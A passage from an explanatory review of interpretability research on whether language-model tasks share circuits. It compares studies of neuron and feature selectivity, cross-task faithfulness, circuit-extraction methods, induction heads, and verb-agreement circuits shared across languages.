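The "Mary and John" task is more puzzling because the model answers it perfectly. Li and Subramani found that removing the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit built from recurring units would then leave out the units that produce the answer. Another possible reason, for neurons, is that their circuits don't include attention heads, which perform much of the computation for this task in GPT-2.

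Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, compared with −0.2% for components. Mean reuse was somewhat higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), mostly because of addition, where it was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242. A dictionary four times as large did not increase reuse.

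The autoencoders fail to reproduce between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left this remainder intact when they removed units, so some information about the task may have survived there.

The two attribution methods select largely different neurons for the same task. Their circuits overlap by only 0.16 on average, and only addition has an overlap above 0.3. Yet both sets of neurons are selective, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, so a task can have largely different sets of neurons whose removal harms it more than it harms other tasks. A list of "the addition neurons" from one method may therefore be incomplete, even if it passes every test in this section.

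### Setting the two studies side by side

| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters | Five, roughly 2 to 4 billion |
| Tasks | 46 in four domains | Six |
| Units | Neurons | Components and neurons, with features in one model |
| Selection | Top 0.1% by total score over all examples | Top 10% per example, kept if present in half |
| Main replacement value | Alternative input | Zero |
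| "Own" damage | Another task from the same domain | The same task on new examples |
| Recurrence across examples | Not measured | Measured |

Both studies find that neurons are causally selective, and their agreement is somewhat more convincing because they share so little in their models, tasks and methods. Li and Subramani show that neurons can be selective for a task, while Han and colleagues provide most of the evidence that neurons serve a whole domain. Li and Subramani's tasks include only one closely related pair, the two sets of science questions. Those two do share many neurons, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeds 0.19. Only Li and Subramani tested whole components, so these experiments don't show whether components become more selective in models of 24 billion parameters or more.

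The low reuse of neurons doesn't necessarily contradict Han and colleagues' conclusion, because the two measures can give different results. Suppose a neuron matters a lot in one fifth of all addition problems. The consensus circuit leaves it out because it doesn't reach the threshold of appearing in half of the examples. But its total score will be high in every large sample, so a ranking by total score will select it each time.

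Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested whether a domain's neurons are stable across samples of text in six mixture-of-experts models. They gathered documents on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code, and split each subject's documents into two halves of 64. For each half, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two halves on the same subject shared 58 to 74% of their neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. A domain's neurons can therefore be stable across samples even if they differ between single examples.

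Their score measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, not how much it affects the answer, so it is closer to a measure of response selectivity than of causal selectivity. The neurons identified also depended on the format of the text. For the same subject, the neurons found with multiple-choice questions and those found with texts for open-ended generation overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples in the same format.

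### Three explanations

Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one reason why components overlap. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so a head or an MLP block has to carry many features. Two tasks can therefore share a block while relying on different features in it. This could happen even without superposition, since an MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons and two tasks could use entirely different ones.

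Mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern. Most experts serve several domains, as the standing committees described earlier suggest, but Zhou and colleagues found that each domain has its own neurons inside these mixed experts. The neurons selected within an expert for two samples from the same subject overlapped 22 to 40 points more than neurons drawn at random from the same experts. So a coarse unit can look general because it contains many specialised parts. If superposition within neurons were an important reason that neurons look general, features should separate tasks better than neurons do. They didn't in Gemma 2 2B, although imperfect autoencoders could explain that result.

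Alternatively, MLP blocks may do work that every task requires, such as supplying stored knowledge or turning tokens into a more useful representation. This would explain why 14 of them appear in every circuit of Llama-3.2-3B. Almost no individual neurons appear in every task's neuron circuit, but the neurons that do this general work could have been missed. Neither study's method would find neurons with the same activation on both inputs of a pair, whereas zeroing a whole block removes them too. One test would be to zero only the neurons in the 14 shared blocks that belong to no task's circuit. If performance on all six tasks still collapsed, the blocks would contain neurons that do general work and that the neuron circuits had left out.

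Han and colleagues suggest that neurons separate because this protects against two kinds of interference between computations. One arises while the model processes a text. A detective story may require a reader to eliminate suspects by logic, infer motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through a particular window, all while parsing the sentences. If the same neurons carried all this information, the signals could become impossible to tell apart. The other kind is the overwriting during learning mentioned earlier, long known as catastrophic interference.

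Language tasks have the lowest overlap with other domains, at 1.0%. This fits the account, because language processing accompanies every other kind of reasoning in text and so would be disrupted most by mixed signals. However, most of the language tasks involve predicting the next word of a sentence, whereas the other domains mostly use questions or problems, so the difference in format could also explain the low overlap.

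Interference remains a hypothesis, because Han and colleagues studied models that had already been trained. A proper test would vary the training, for example by teaching one model two abilities together and a second model the same abilities in sequence, and then compare how far the abilities' neurons separate in each. Records of ordinary training would also help. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance keeps changing during the main phase of training and hardly changes during later fine-tuning. The interference hypothesis would predict that the domains' neurons separate further as the ranking changes, but Zhou and colleagues did not report whether this happens.

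The three explanations are compatible. Pressure against interference could separate the neurons, the size of the blocks could hide that separation, and some parts of the same blocks could serve every task.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organisation that mirrors the human brain. Their experiments do show that dividing tasks according to brain research predicts which ones share neurons in a model better than similarity in their wording does.

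However, nobody has tested many of the tasks in people, so the brain side of the comparison is still a hypothesis for those tasks. If people used their language network to solve the stacking problems, the model would resemble the brain less, even though the overlap between the model's neurons would be unchanged.

The resemblance is also limited to how neurons are grouped. The brain's networks occupy different areas, whereas the important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers of the models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* uses a different analysis, linking skills to groups of modules, and reaches a more cautious conclusion. It finds that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems and partly resemble the more distributed organisation of bird and small mammal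 brains.

Han and colleagues go further and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models, which developed so differently. But the two cases are not fully independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write about feelings, falling objects and equations in different ways and often in different documents. A model could pick up these divisions from its training data without being shaped by the same pressures as a brain.

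Han and colleagues point out that researchers could use the models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. They could also test the approach on the existing 46 tasks by scanning people performing them, calculating how similar the brain responses are for each of the 1,035 pairs of tasks, and checking whether the pairs that share the most neurons in the models also produce the most similar responses in people.

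## Running one task on another task's circuit

Kisako and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness for arithmetic and grammar by keeping only one task's circuit and running the model on the other task. This tests whether the units that the two tasks share are enough to perform either one, whereas removing units shows only what a task needs.

### The sufficiency test

Suppose task B is verb agreement and task A is any other task whose circuit consists of connections between components. Hanna and colleagues start with the same clean and altered runs as in activation patching, which give the task scores m and m₀. They then run the clean prompt again to get the score m_A. In this run, each connection in A's circuit carries what its source component computes, and all other connections carry the values saved from the altered run.

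The faithfulness of A's circuit on task B is then

F(A→B) = (m_A − m₀) / (m − m₀)

In the earlier patching example, m was 3.0 and m₀ was −2.0. If the model scores 0.5 with only A's circuit intact, then F is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

B's own circuit rarely scores exactly 1, so it helps to divide by its score:

T(A→B) = F(A→B) / F(B→B)

Kisako and colleagues' number-word circuit scored 0.61 on symbolic sums, and the symbolic circuit itself scored 0.60. The ratio of the first score to the second, T, is 1.02, so the transfer is complete.

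Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the same results, T is 0.40 from verb agreement to symbolic sums and about −0.01 in the other direction. This may happen because one circuit contains the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may include everything needed to add two, while the circuit for two numbers lacks a step. Size also matters, because a larger circuit keeps more connections that happen to help. Or the circuits may share only some of their parts, and losing the rest may hurt performance on one task more than on the other.

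A high score has two limitations. As with any minimal pair, A's circuit only has to carry the difference between B's clean and altered prompts. B's own circuit can also include connections that work against B's right answer, and A's circuit may do well because it lacks them, so T can exceed 1.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues used this test to look for a counterpart to the brain's language network in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal tasks, which require getting the form of language right, with functional tasks, which require using language to reason or recall facts.

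| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Verb agreement | The "Mary and John" task |
| Pronoun gender ("Maria said that", she) | Which object is in which box |
| Choosing between "never" and "ever" | Which colour an object has |
| Naming a category ("Roses are a type of", flower) | Completing a date range with a later year |
| Plurals of invented words (one trult, two trults) | Naming a country's capital, or the reverse |

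They extracted each task's circuit with EAP-IG from 500 examples, using the 85% threshold described earlier. If the models had a single network for formal language, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
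| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps give little support to a formal-language network, because formal circuits share barely more with each other than with functional circuits. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the later-year task was grouped with the formal tasks and the category task with the functional ones. The overlaps are still well above chance, since realistic random circuits mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02.

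Cross-task faithfulness separates formal tasks from functional ones better. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits perform them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster with no functional task in it. They found the same split when they required circuits to recover 90% of performance, and when they built circuits from whole components or from single positions in their outputs.

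Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap ignores how much each shared connection contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, for an overlap of 20 / 180 = 0.11. Each circuit will perform the other's task fairly well if those 20 connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, but cross-task faithfulness will be close to zero if they contribute little by themselves.

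Some of the shared connections are of the second kind. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and 69% of the connections common to all circuits linked one MLP block to another, at every depth of the network. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. It makes up half or more of a typical circuit, but it can't be enough to perform the tasks, because formal circuits contain it and still score close to zero on functional tasks. It also doesn't account for most of the overlap measured by the index, since leaving it out lowered the median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

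Cross-task faithfulness can be high even when two circuits hardly overlap. Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks without sentences, so that "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" became "1842 < 18". In Llama-3-8B, the circuits for the two versions of this task had little overlap but high cross-task faithfulness. Even circuits for nearly identical tasks seldom had an overlap above 0.5, so an overlap of 0.3 between circuits of this kind indicates considerable similarity.

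The separation between formal and functional tasks is weak. A median of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, while that task's own circuit recovers at least 85%. The formal tasks therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the functional ones, but this does not show that they run on one mechanism. Circuit size also affects the scores. The category circuit, which is about twelve times as large as the pronoun circuit, is among the best at performing other tasks.

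Hanna and colleagues suggest that the models have a loose pool of formal mechanisms, and that several combinations of these mechanisms can perform the same task. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. Degeneracy counts against a language module in the strict sense, because a module should be necessary for its tasks as well as sufficient.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

If several circuits can perform one task, two researchers might extract different circuits and wrongly conclude they found different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were.

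The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data, with 703 lower-case words of matched length in each. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which starts from the whole network and tests connections one by one. It removes a connection if giving it the value from an altered prompt changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. They extracted 75 circuits in total, using five Pythia models, five conditions and three fresh samples of words for each.

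| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable. But a circuit works almost as well on the other conditions as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits for rare and common words differ in structure without any reliable sign that they compute different things.

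Much of the structural difference is noise from the extraction. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87 to 93% appeared in just one of that condition's three samples. ACDC removes connections in sequence, so when two routes through the network do the same job, a small difference in the inputs can decide which route it keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked for a common core. In the models larger than 70M, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A stricter core, limited to connections found in all five, recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. This fits the idea that the routes are interchangeable, because the stricter core excludes any route that ACDC picks in most conditions but not all.

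The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the two rarer bands used one mechanism and the two more common bands used another. The control contains words from every band, so its circuit could include both mechanisms. Each mechanism would then appear in three of the five conditions, and the core would contain both and perform well on everything. The transfer results do count against this possibility, because if it were true, circuits from one pair of bands would fail on the other pair.

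The circuits do not fail on other frequency bands, but they transfer better in one direction than the other, which the averages in the table don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the others. This seems plausible, but it also means that circuits for common words lack something that helps with rare ones.

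Each circuit also keeps a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on its own condition. This advantage disappears under zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that it came from the altered-prompt values. However, zero ablation leaves the three largest models close to 0% accuracy, where hardly any advantage could be detected. Their separate patching experiment is more convincing. In the four larger models, they copied the internal state at the end of one prompt into another prompt. The output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

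They repeated the main tests on verb agreement with another 75 circuits. Transfer was again broad, and only the 410M model showed a statistically significant advantage, 1.9 points, for a circuit's own band. The earlier asymmetry did not recur, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones.

### A model with two known mechanisms

Finding no specialization means little if the method could not have detected specialization. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task that has two separate solutions. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

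Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before extracting circuits, the researchers used ablation to check that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP blocks, and six of the seven models passed. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and performed equally well on new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and adding the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Running one rule on the other rule's circuit gave an accuracy of 0.577, compared with 0.5 for guessing between the two candidate answers.

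The same procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate, but it might miss a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for all positions in the prompt at once, so it could not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions.

### Scoring by connection and by unit

A cross-task score also depends on whether the researcher leaves individual connections or whole units intact. Suppose a circuit contains only one of an attention head's outgoing connections, the one to the MLP block in layer 5. Scoring by connection gives the head's normal output to that block and the altered value to every other later component. Scoring by unit gives the normal output to all of them.

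Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on the strict core, the connections found in all five conditions of the copying task. Scoring by unit raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who scored only by unit would conclude that the strict core is nearly the whole mechanism, although its connections do little by themselves.

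Scoring by unit is legitimate if the claim is only about which heads and blocks a task uses. It is misleading if a researcher extracts a list of connections and then credits the list with the effects of connections outside it. Coarser scoring doesn't always hide differences between tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, circuits made of whole components, which contained about a quarter of all components on average, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly than circuits made of connections did.

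### Variants of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They argue that examples of a single task can depend on different mechanisms, and that the usual practice of extracting one circuit per task hides this.

A circuit can be faithful to two tasks without the tasks sharing a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what a given box contains. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A third circuit, extracted from an even mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. This mixed circuit was largely the two single-task circuits put together. Of its connections, 28% were in both of them, 15%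 only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A transfer test can therefore provide evidence about shared mechanisms only if each circuit is extracted from one task alone.

Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on the other variants of the same kind. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than scores vary when the test prompts are resampled. They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

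| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary and John" task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median overlap | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each circuit was faithful to the other's variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). If each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded (63%). Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

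Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions grew further apart. Overlap between the circuits also fell, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. The 86 pairs with transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

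### One circuit per mechanism

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before extracting any circuits. Their version of this has four steps.

1. Estimate every connection's effect on each example separately, instead of averaging over the dataset.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per example and cluster the examples with a standard algorithm.
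4. Extract one circuit from each cluster with an existing method.

When the examples came from different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. The sorting also largely recovered the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. All of the "Mary and John" examples and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits clearly divided the test prompts by variant in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups of examples.

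For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Within tasks, the method also had an advantage because Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of variants. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and someone still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

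Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits that perform the same function, while Rai and colleagues found circuits for the same task that can't replace each other. Differences in what each team varied explain most of this conflict. Making words rarer doesn't change the steps needed to copy a sequence. Adding a third person to a story or a third number to a sum may require an extra step, so one would expect transfer to fail in one direction.

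The two studies also agree on the one task they share. Sequence completion is the same kind of copying that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried one structural change in the 160M model, removing the ten unrelated words from the prompt. The circuits with and without those words overlapped by 0.539, and transfer was 96.7% efficient. Copying may have one main mechanism in these models, while entity binding has several. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms for binding.

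The extraction methods differ too. ACDC tests each removal by patching and stops at a threshold, so its circuits vary in size. Rai and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits always contain 5% of the connections, chosen by estimated effect. This difference alone doesn't explain the disagreement, though. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, the circuits shared only 28% to 60% of their connections with the ACDC circuits, and the advantage for a circuit's own band never exceeded 4.6 points. EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC circuits performed poorly, so the researchers also tried larger ones and got the same result.

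The difference in scoring probably contributes more. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often the model's top answer was right, while Rai and colleagues measured the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Suppose this lead is 5 in the full model and −1 on the altered prompt. A circuit that reduces the lead to 1 still gives the right answer, so it loses no accuracy, but its faithfulness is only (1 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.33. Accuracy can therefore make transfer look complete even when the circuit loses much of the lead.

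The two teams also set different standards for success. Rai and colleagues count any shortfall beyond the noise as a failure. Their noise estimate comes from resampling the test prompts and doesn't include the variation from extracting a circuit again on new examples. By their standard, the 1.4B model's result of 92.1% in one direction and 71.7% in the other would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the same result as broad transfer with an asymmetry. Testing both sets of tasks in one model, with one extraction method and both scores, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

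### What overlap can show

Together, the two studies show that an overlap value alone is a poor guide to whether one task can run on another task's circuit. Circuits with an overlap of 0.37 did the same work in Pythia-1.4B, while in Rai and colleagues' experiments, pairs that did not transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45. These values are not directly comparable because the models and circuit sizes differ, but the same problem arises within one study, where the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

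Overlap between circuits is more useful when compared with the overlap between repeated extractions of the same circuit. In the two-rule models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, while repeated extractions under one rule overlapped by 0.789, and the mechanisms were different. In Pythia-1.4B, the corresponding values were 0.366 and 0.385. A gap as large as the one in the two-rule models is a good reason to suspect two mechanisms and run a transfer test, but a gap of about 0.02 is not, even when it is statistically reliable.

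A high overlap between two tasks' circuits cannot establish a shared mechanism, because the few connections that differ may be the ones the second task needs. Running the second task successfully on the first task's circuit is better evidence, since it shows that the same connections are enough for both tasks. A connection could still carry different kinds of information in each.

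## Checking that a shared component does the same work

Even if one task runs well on another task's circuit, the two may not be related. If they share a head that moves information to the end of the prompt, most other tasks may need that head too.

Researchers can rule out parts that every task needs by finding the circuits for unrelated tasks and removing any units that also appear in those circuits. They can then check that each remaining unit does the same work by comparing what it reads and writes in each task. For an attention head, this means measuring which tokens it attends to and which words its output makes more likely. The most direct test is to exchange activations between the tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months.

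### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

In an early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads that is tiny by current standards.

One task was indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), with prompts such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to". The other was the coloured-objects task, in which the prompt gives a solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name in the first task. In the second, it always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

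Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching. Ordinary activation patching can't tell whether a head affects the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. In path patching, the researcher changes one head's output, holds the later heads at their original values except for those under study, and measures the effect that travels along that path. Working backwards from the answer, Merullo and colleagues found these groups:

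| Heads | Names | Colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that "Robert" has appeared before | Detect that "pencil" has appeared before |
| Three inhibition heads | Steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Active, but give no useful signal |
| One negative mover head | Makes "Robert" less likely | Mostly idle |
| Three content-gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Tell the mover heads which object the question is about |
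| Mover heads | Copy "Matthew" to the output | Copy a colour to the output |

Both circuits detect a repeated word and use the repetition to select what to copy. In the name task, the repeated word is the one to avoid, and in the colour task it identifies the object whose colour the model should copy.

When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contained 32 different heads between them. Of these, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes would have an index of about 0.04. The seven heads found in only one circuit were the inhibition heads, the negative mover head and the content gatherers.

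Evidence about what the heads do is more informative. The most important mover heads attend to names in one task and colours in the other. In both tasks, the more a head attends to a word, the more its output favours that word, so these heads copy in both. To test the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what choosing randomly among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

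### Making one circuit behave like the other

In the second task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads work as they do with names, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads avoid those colours. They therefore manually split the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head equally between the two wrong colours.

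Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to set the attention. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong colours would help even if the tasks had nothing else in common. The change in the mover heads is better evidence. On the 496 examples the model had already answered correctly, these heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the link from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as it does for names.

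Merullo and colleagues' result shows that the same connection can serve both tasks, although the unaltered model makes little use of it for colours. They did not exchange activations between the tasks by inserting an inhibition head's output from a sentence about Matthew and Robert into a question about pencils.

### What the 78% can support

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that studies like this one don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Its component circuits overlapped heavily even between addition and science questions, so a large overlap between names and colours does not imply that the model treats them as similar problems. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because most of the components common to its circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks, while the 78% figure counts only attention heads.

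Merullo and colleagues also looked at two less similar tasks, completing a date range with a later year and naming a country's capital. Between 17% and 25% of the components in the circuits for these tasks also belonged to the name or colour circuits, so the 78% overlap between those two circuits looks exceptional.

But that comparison is too favourable, because the search for the name and colour circuits patched only attention heads, so no MLP block could count as shared. MLP blocks make up about half the components in the date and capital circuits (9 of 18 and 9 of 16). Among attention heads alone, the figures rise to between 33% and 57%. On the same measure, 25 of the 28 heads in the colour circuit (89%) also belong to the name circuit.

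Another rough check is to take the 25 heads that the name and colour circuits share and remove any that also appear in the date or capital circuits. At most eight do, so at least 17 remain. Names and colours therefore seem to share more than all four tasks have in common, although comparing them with more than two other tasks might remove more heads. The subtraction can also remove too much. Four of the removed heads are mover heads that the model also uses to retrieve capitals, but the copying they do is a real part of what names and colours share.

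The overlap also depends on model size. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two bigger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the names task still acted as mover or negative mover heads on the colours task. Larger models may have several heads that can do the same job, so two tasks could use the same algorithm with different heads.

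### Induction heads

The standard example of a general-purpose component is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Robert gave" and later "Robert", the head attends to "gave" and can make the model more likely to predict that word next.

The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They show the model a random sequence twice and check whether the head attends to the right place when the sequence repeats. Merullo and colleagues ran this test, and many of the heads that detect repetition in the name and colour circuits passed it.

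Three of these heads also belong to the circuit for date ranges. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they attend from the final "17" to the "32" that followed the first "17". MLP blocks then favour numbers above 32. The heads follow the same rule as before, but now their output sets a lower limit instead of marking a name to avoid. Finding an induction head in two circuits suggests that both tasks involve repetition, but gives little evidence of how the model uses that repetition.

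Recent work supports a broad role for this kind of copying but doesn't establish its limits. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task that induction heads can solve, and the circuits for it transferred well between rare and common words. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that models learn from examples in a prompt by applying the same retrieval operations to new material, and cites a 2026 analysis by Andy Arditi, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Reusing these operations could explain the overlaps that the paper reports, but its own experiments did not test this explanation.

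Induction may not matter equally in every model, though. Induction heads usually rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Xu found that one model depends on these earlier heads for the "Mary and John" task, while another does better without them.

### Agreement across languages

Verb agreement is well suited to an exchange between two languages, because the words differ but the grammatical property is the same. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied verb agreement in English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B model.

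The same attention head in layer 13 had a large effect on the verb in both languages. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along one direction. A neuron in the MLP block of the same layer responded to this signal. Positive activations of the neuron favoured plural verbs such as "are", and negative activations favoured singular ones such as "is".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found in English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This switched the verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction switched them back. Most of the model's other leading predictions stayed the same, so the intervention did not just disrupt the model.

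The circuits are not identical. The MLP block in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish and contains neurons that favour non-English verbs. A plausible reading is that the model determines the subject's number in a format shared by both languages, then uses partly separate neurons to produce the verb. The result held less well in Gemma 2 2B, where the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

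In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts asked for a verb form directly, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". For each language, they patched every attention head's output between prompts with different subjects, such as "I" and "he", and measured how far this restored the right ending. They then correlated the resulting maps of important heads.

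The maps were clearly similar among languages that change the verb to match the subject, even those not closely related. They were less similar between these languages and ones such as Swedish, where the verb stays the same. English changes the verb only for "he", "she" and "it", and in exactly these cases its map was more similar to those of the conjugating languages.

Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuitry when languages require the same grammatical operation. The similarity among conjugating languages supports this, but the contrast with the other languages is harder to interpret. If the verb doesn't change, both prompts have the same right answer, so patching has less to restore. The resulting map may be mostly noise, and noisy maps correlate poorly with any other map. This would also explain why the non-conjugating languages didn't resemble each other, and why English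 looked less similar when its verb didn't change.

Gidi and colleagues also checked whether heads that were important in two languages attended to the same things in both. They split each head's attention into three shares: the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else. The average similarity between languages was 0.93, but "everything else" takes up about 70% of the attention, so almost any two profiles will look alike. Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which they present as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A comparison with randomly paired heads would show whether 0.93 is higher than chance.

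Gidi and colleagues patched activations only within each language. Their study therefore shows that the same heads are important in many languages, but the evidence that the heads' signals are interchangeable between languages still comes from English and Spanish.

### Questions, relative clauses and clefts

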